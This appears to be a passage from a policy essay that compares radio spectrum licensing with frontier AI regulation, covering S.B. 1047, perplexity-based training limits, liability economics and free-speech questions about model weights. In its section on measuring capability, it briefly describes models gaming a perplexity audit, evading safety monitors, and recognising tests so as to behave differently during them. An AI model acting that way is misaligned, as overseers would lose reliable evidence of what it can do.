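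Several members of Congress had warned that the bill would discourage open-source AI by making developers liable for misuse and forcing them to build "kill switches". Lessig replied that a developer would only have to take reasonable care to prevent very serious harm, a duty he thought every other industry already had. The kill-switch requirement applied only to models under the developer's control, and Lessig compared it to requiring circuit breakers in electrical grids.

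Nobel and colleagues had concluded that open-weight developers could not have met the bill's continuing duties. Lessig's argument is stronger on shutdown, since the shutdown duty did not cover copies that other people controlled. His answer on liability is less complete, because the duty of reasonable care also covered modified versions of a model. A developer that publishes its weights has to take all its precautions in advance, because it cannot watch for misuse and respond to it as a developer with private weights can. A court might have found some open releases careless for that reason.

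Lessig's two positions are consistent. He objected to letting the owner of a band keep out rivals, and S.B. 1047 would not have let one company keep out another. But his support for the bill is not evidence that he would accept a law requiring government approval.

### Crowding, distance and the off switch

Two nearby transmitters on the same frequency interfere with each other, but a million people can copy a model's weights and the last copy works as well as the first. Running a model takes chips and electricity, which are scarce, but people buy those in ordinary markets.

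The original reason for licensing radio therefore does not apply to AI. Coase's alternative, in which neighbors bargain over interference, also fits AI poorly. Two radio stations can negotiate because each knows who the other is, but the victim of a phishing email cannot know in advance which of millions of AI users will send it.

AI systems can still crowd shared facilities. If thousands of agents send requests to one website, it may slow down for everyone. But the site's owner can limit requests without anyone having to approve the models, much as Wi-Fi devices share a channel by taking turns.

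Radio interference also fades with distance, so stations in distant cities can use the same frequency. But an attack on a computer network using an AI model can work about as well from another continent as from next door.

When a transmitter shuts off, its interference stops. Shutting down an AI agent can stop an attack in progress, but it will not recover files the agent has already stolen or contain a virus someone has made with a model's help.

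Some radio harm is permanent too. If a blacked-out strip on the San Juan weather radar had hidden wind shear from a pilot and led to a crash, turning off the Wi-Fi device afterward would not have undone it. Some AI harm ends quickly, as when a company shuts off a chatbot that has been giving bad advice. The share of harm that authorities can still prevent after discovering it therefore varies within each field as well as between them.

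### Tracing a source and finding a control point

An interfering radio signal can help locate its transmitter, but a phishing email usually contains nothing that identifies the model that wrote it. If the sender used a model on a company's servers, the company may have an account name and a record of the requests. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) argues that firms providing access to models are often in the best position to detect and stop abuse. This applies to companies that host open models as well as to developers of closed ones. A user of a hosted model can therefore be easier to trace than a CB radio operator was, but someone running a private copy is harder to trace than either.

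Radio regulators have a convenient control point in the equipment, because manufacturers build a power limit into each device. AI has several possible control points, but none works the way a built-in power limit does.

Chips are the closest equivalent to radio equipment, because few companies make the advanced ones and governments can restrict their sale. But a Wi-Fi radio does one job, while an AI chip can run almost any model, approved or not. Data centers are easier to locate, so a regulator can identify most of the companies able to train a frontier model. Hosting companies could also refuse to run unapproved models. That would affect most people who want to use a very large model, since few own enough hardware, but it would not stop a well-funded attacker with private servers or anyone who needs only a smaller model.

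All of these controls work best before a model's weights become public. Approval of radio devices also becomes less effective after they are sold. Internet providers turned off radar detection, for example, but each had to alter its own equipment. With an open model, one person can remove the safeguards and share the altered version with everyone else.

### Across a border

Radio signals cross borders, but most weaken quickly, so countries usually need to coordinate only the stations near the border. Powerful AM stations like Brinkley's are an exception. They also gave both sides a reason to negotiate, because each country's broadcasters could interfere with the other's.

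Weights reach every country as soon as a developer posts them, so the most permissive country with a capable developer can determine what is available everywhere. Countries might still agree to limit dangerous releases if all of them feared the same attacks. However, the Havana agreement gave Mexico a share of protected channels, and a treaty on AI models could not offer each country such a share.

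### Measuring what a model can do

The FCC limits an ordinary CB radio to four watts. Any competent laboratory can check whether a radio complies, and physics links power to how far the signal will interfere. Deciding how much interference counts as harmful is harder, even in radio, but a manufacturer at least knows what limit its device must meet.

Most frontier AI laws measure models by the computation used to train them, but that measure is becoming less reliable. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve — and Says OpenAI's Speed Limit Won't Work*, reports Anthropic's disclosure that most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, each took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. If that count covers every stage of training, these models fall below the threshold in California's law.

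In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist proposed a different measure. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, wants developers to compare their models by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text it has not seen. At each step the model gives a probability to every token that might come next. Its log-perplexity is

L = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

where p₁ is the probability it gave to the token that actually came first, p₂ the probability it gave to the second, and n is the number of tokens. Lower is better. Using natural logarithms, a model that gave every correct token a 40 percent chance would score 0.92, and one that gave each a 50 percent chance would score 0.69. Researchers also call this number pretraining loss, because they measure it after the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text.

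OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 models, measured on material from its own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) calculates that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and then by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. Pachocki expects major new abilities when the loss reaches around 0.68 to 0.70, though he does not know which ones.

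He also suggested "common limits" for the industry, in a passage that Davidmanheim (2026) quotes at length in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*. Developers would commit not to cross a limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, until they could understand and monitor AI behavior well enough to meet a specific goal. A week later, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, made a broader case for limiting how capable AI becomes relative to people.

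Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied in December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the data and published Anthropic's own, but he saw problems with using loss as a limit. After pretraining, developers use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results on tasks such as writing code. This can make a model much more capable, but pretraining loss does not reflect it. Kaplan illustrated the point with OpenAI's models, using the loss figures OpenAI had published and Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. Faisal gives the numbers:

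| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.88 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which was more capable. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical losses, but their scores rose from 130 to 140. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, describes a further worry at Anthropic that a limit on pretraining would encourage companies to rely more on reinforcement learning, which has its own safety problems.

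Comparing models from different companies is also difficult, because each company divides text into tokens differently. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, which lowers its perplexity per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, and the logarithms for the whole passage add up to 90. A model that splits the passage into 100 tokens scores 0.90, while one that splits it into 130 scores 0.69, which would put it inside Pachocki's window. OpenAI employees replied that this is easy to correct, and they are probably right, since an evaluator could test every model on the same text and divide by the number of characters instead of tokens.

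Cheating is harder to prevent with AI models than on the airwaves. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, imagine a model that never produces the letter Z. It could still be extremely capable, but its perplexity would be infinite because it would give zero probability to any token containing a Z. An auditor would notice that trick but might miss a subtler one, so auditors would need to read the training code and data, and perhaps train the model further to bring out hidden abilities.

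Larsen and colleagues also warn that companies would keep finding better training methods under the limit. If a company later broke the limit, or someone stole the methods, capabilities could jump. They still support a limit on perplexity, because even a temporary slowdown would provide more time, but they would add restrictions on research into new methods. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, considers perplexity useful but says it leaves out at least half of what matters.

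Kaplan would combine a capability score taken after all training, tests of whether a model can evade safety monitors, and an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Auditors inside the companies would check the results. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* had already proposed tracking how much AI research is done by AI. Pachocki also wanted other measurements alongside perplexity, so he and Kaplan disagree more about whether to base a limit on loss than about what to measure.

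Combining measures is sensible, but it does not let a regulator measure a model's capabilities the way a wattmeter measures a transmitter's power. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. Pachocki expects models to become better at recognizing when someone is testing them. The FCC's first radar test for Wi-Fi devices failed because it was unrealistic, but a model might recognize even a realistic test and deliberately behave differently during it. The FCC can also buy a router in a shop and test it, while an evaluator needs a company's cooperation to examine an unreleased model.

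### When to check before harm occurs

In 1984 the economist Steven Shavell asked when it is better to regulate a dangerous activity in advance and when to let victims sue afterward. He identified four considerations, which apply to both radio and AI:

| Consideration | Favors regulation in advance if | Wi-Fi near a weather radar | Frontier model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the risk | The regulator knows more than the company | Federal agencies knew the radars' signals and locations | The developer usually knows more, but may also miss dangerous abilities |
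| Ability to pay | The harm could exceed the company's assets | A small internet provider could not pay for a plane crash | Even a large developer could not pay for an epidemic |
| Chance of escaping a lawsuit | Victims often cannot identify who is responsible | Agents can usually find the device | Good records may exist for a hosted model, but not for a private copy |
| Administrative cost | Checking everyone is cheap compared with lawsuits | One test covers every unit of a model | There are few models, but each is expensive to evaluate |

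The limit on what a company can pay matters most for very large harms. Suppose a developer with $300 million in assets releases a model that has a 5 percent chance of causing $1 billion of damage, and a precaution costing $25 million would remove the risk. The precaution would save the public $50 million on average, but it would save the developer only $15 million, because the developer cannot lose more than $300 million. The threat of a lawsuit would therefore not give the developer enough reason to buy the precaution.

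Liability works better for smaller harms with a clear source, because the victim can probably prove what happened and collect damages. Shavell thought the best policy would often use both methods, and this seems true of AI.

His framework leaves out how much of the harm people can still stop after they discover it. The following numbers are invented to show why that matters. A new model has a 5 percent chance of containing a serious fault, which would cause $1 billion of harm if nobody intervened. A review before release catches 80 percent of such faults and costs $20 million, including the cost of delay. Without a review, the fault comes to light only after release, when the authorities can stop a share s of the harm. The average benefit of a review is then

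0.8 × 0.05 × $1 billion × (1 − s) = $40 million × (1 − s)

| Harm that can be stopped after discovery (s) | Average harm without a review | Benefit of a review | Benefit minus the $20 million cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | $2.5 million | $2 million | −$18 million |
| 50% | $25 million | $20 million | $0 |
| 10% | $45 million | $36 million | $16 million |

The same fault might fall at 95 percent in a hosted model, which the developer can shut off within hours, and at 10 percent in an open-weight one. But if the fault helps someone make a pathogen, the developer may shut off even a hosted model too late. How a developer releases a model is therefore only a rough guide to whether the model needs a review.

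The result also depends on the size of the harm. If the harm were $10 billion, a review would pay for itself unless the authorities could later stop at least 95 percent of the damage. The benefit shrinks if people can turn to other models. For example, half the harm might happen anyway because a foreign developer has published a similar model. If the authorities could later stop 10 percent of the damage, the benefit of a review would then fall from $36 million to $18 million, less than its cost.

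The same reasoning explains why the FCC checks routers before sale. Switching off a faulty router ends its interference, but it would be hard to find every faulty one after millions have been sold.

### Scarcity, speech and the Constitution

American courts have allowed the government to license broadcasters because there are too few frequencies for everyone who wants one. In *National Broadcasting Co. v. United States* (1943), radio networks challenged FCC rules that limited their control over local stations. The Supreme Court upheld the rules, reasoning that since not everyone can broadcast, the government may choose among applicants without violating the First Amendment right to free speech.

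In *Red Lion Broadcasting Co. v. FCC* (1969), the Court relied on scarcity again when it upheld a rule requiring stations to offer airtime to people they had attacked on air. Five years later it refused to let Florida impose a similar duty on newspapers. In 1997 it declined to extend the scarcity argument to the internet.

The scarcity argument for licensing the airwaves does not apply to model weights, because anyone can copy them. Congress would have to justify requiring approval before release on other grounds, most likely public safety. The government licenses medicines and nuclear reactors for that reason, but neither is speech. If weights are speech, requiring approval before publication would be a prior restraint, the kind of restriction that American courts are most reluctant to allow.

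The closest precedents concern computer code. An article in Lawfare, a site on law and national security, recounts how the State Department refused to let Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, share an encryption program and a paper describing it. He sued, and a federal district court held that the program's source code was speech. An appeals panel agreed in 1999, but the court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case and the government relaxed its rules, so the litigation left no binding appellate precedent.

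The article argues that there is nonetheless no general right to distribute weights, because programmers write source code partly for other people to read, whereas weights are billions of numbers that mean little to a human reader. Another writer in Lawfare disagrees, arguing that language models are themselves a kind of "pure speech" because they model human expression, but admits that this is contestable.

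Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, conclude that the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms behind a model but not its weights. They still describe limits on open release as a form of prior restraint. In Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*, writers who disagreed about the merits of S.B. 1047 agreed that the free speech objection to it was weak. However, that bill did not require government approval, so their conclusion may not apply to a bill that requires it.

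A court could also decide that weights are speech and still allow some regulation of what they do. In 2001 an appeals court treated a program for unlocking DVDs as speech but let the government restrict it because of its function. Whether weights count as protected expression remains an open question, which Trevino and Nikolich (2026) explore in *Securing the Weights*.

Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, recommends building free speech protections into any licensing system for weights without waiting for the legal question to be settled. *Freedman v. Maryland*, a 1965 film censorship case, indicates what those protections might be. The Supreme Court held that a censor must bear the burden of proof and must quickly either approve the film or go to court for a prompt ruling. If courts applied the same standard to AI, a law that blocked a model's release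 for as long as the regulator failed to act would be vulnerable to challenge. A power to block a release for a short, fixed period, followed by a prompt court hearing, would have a better chance of surviving.
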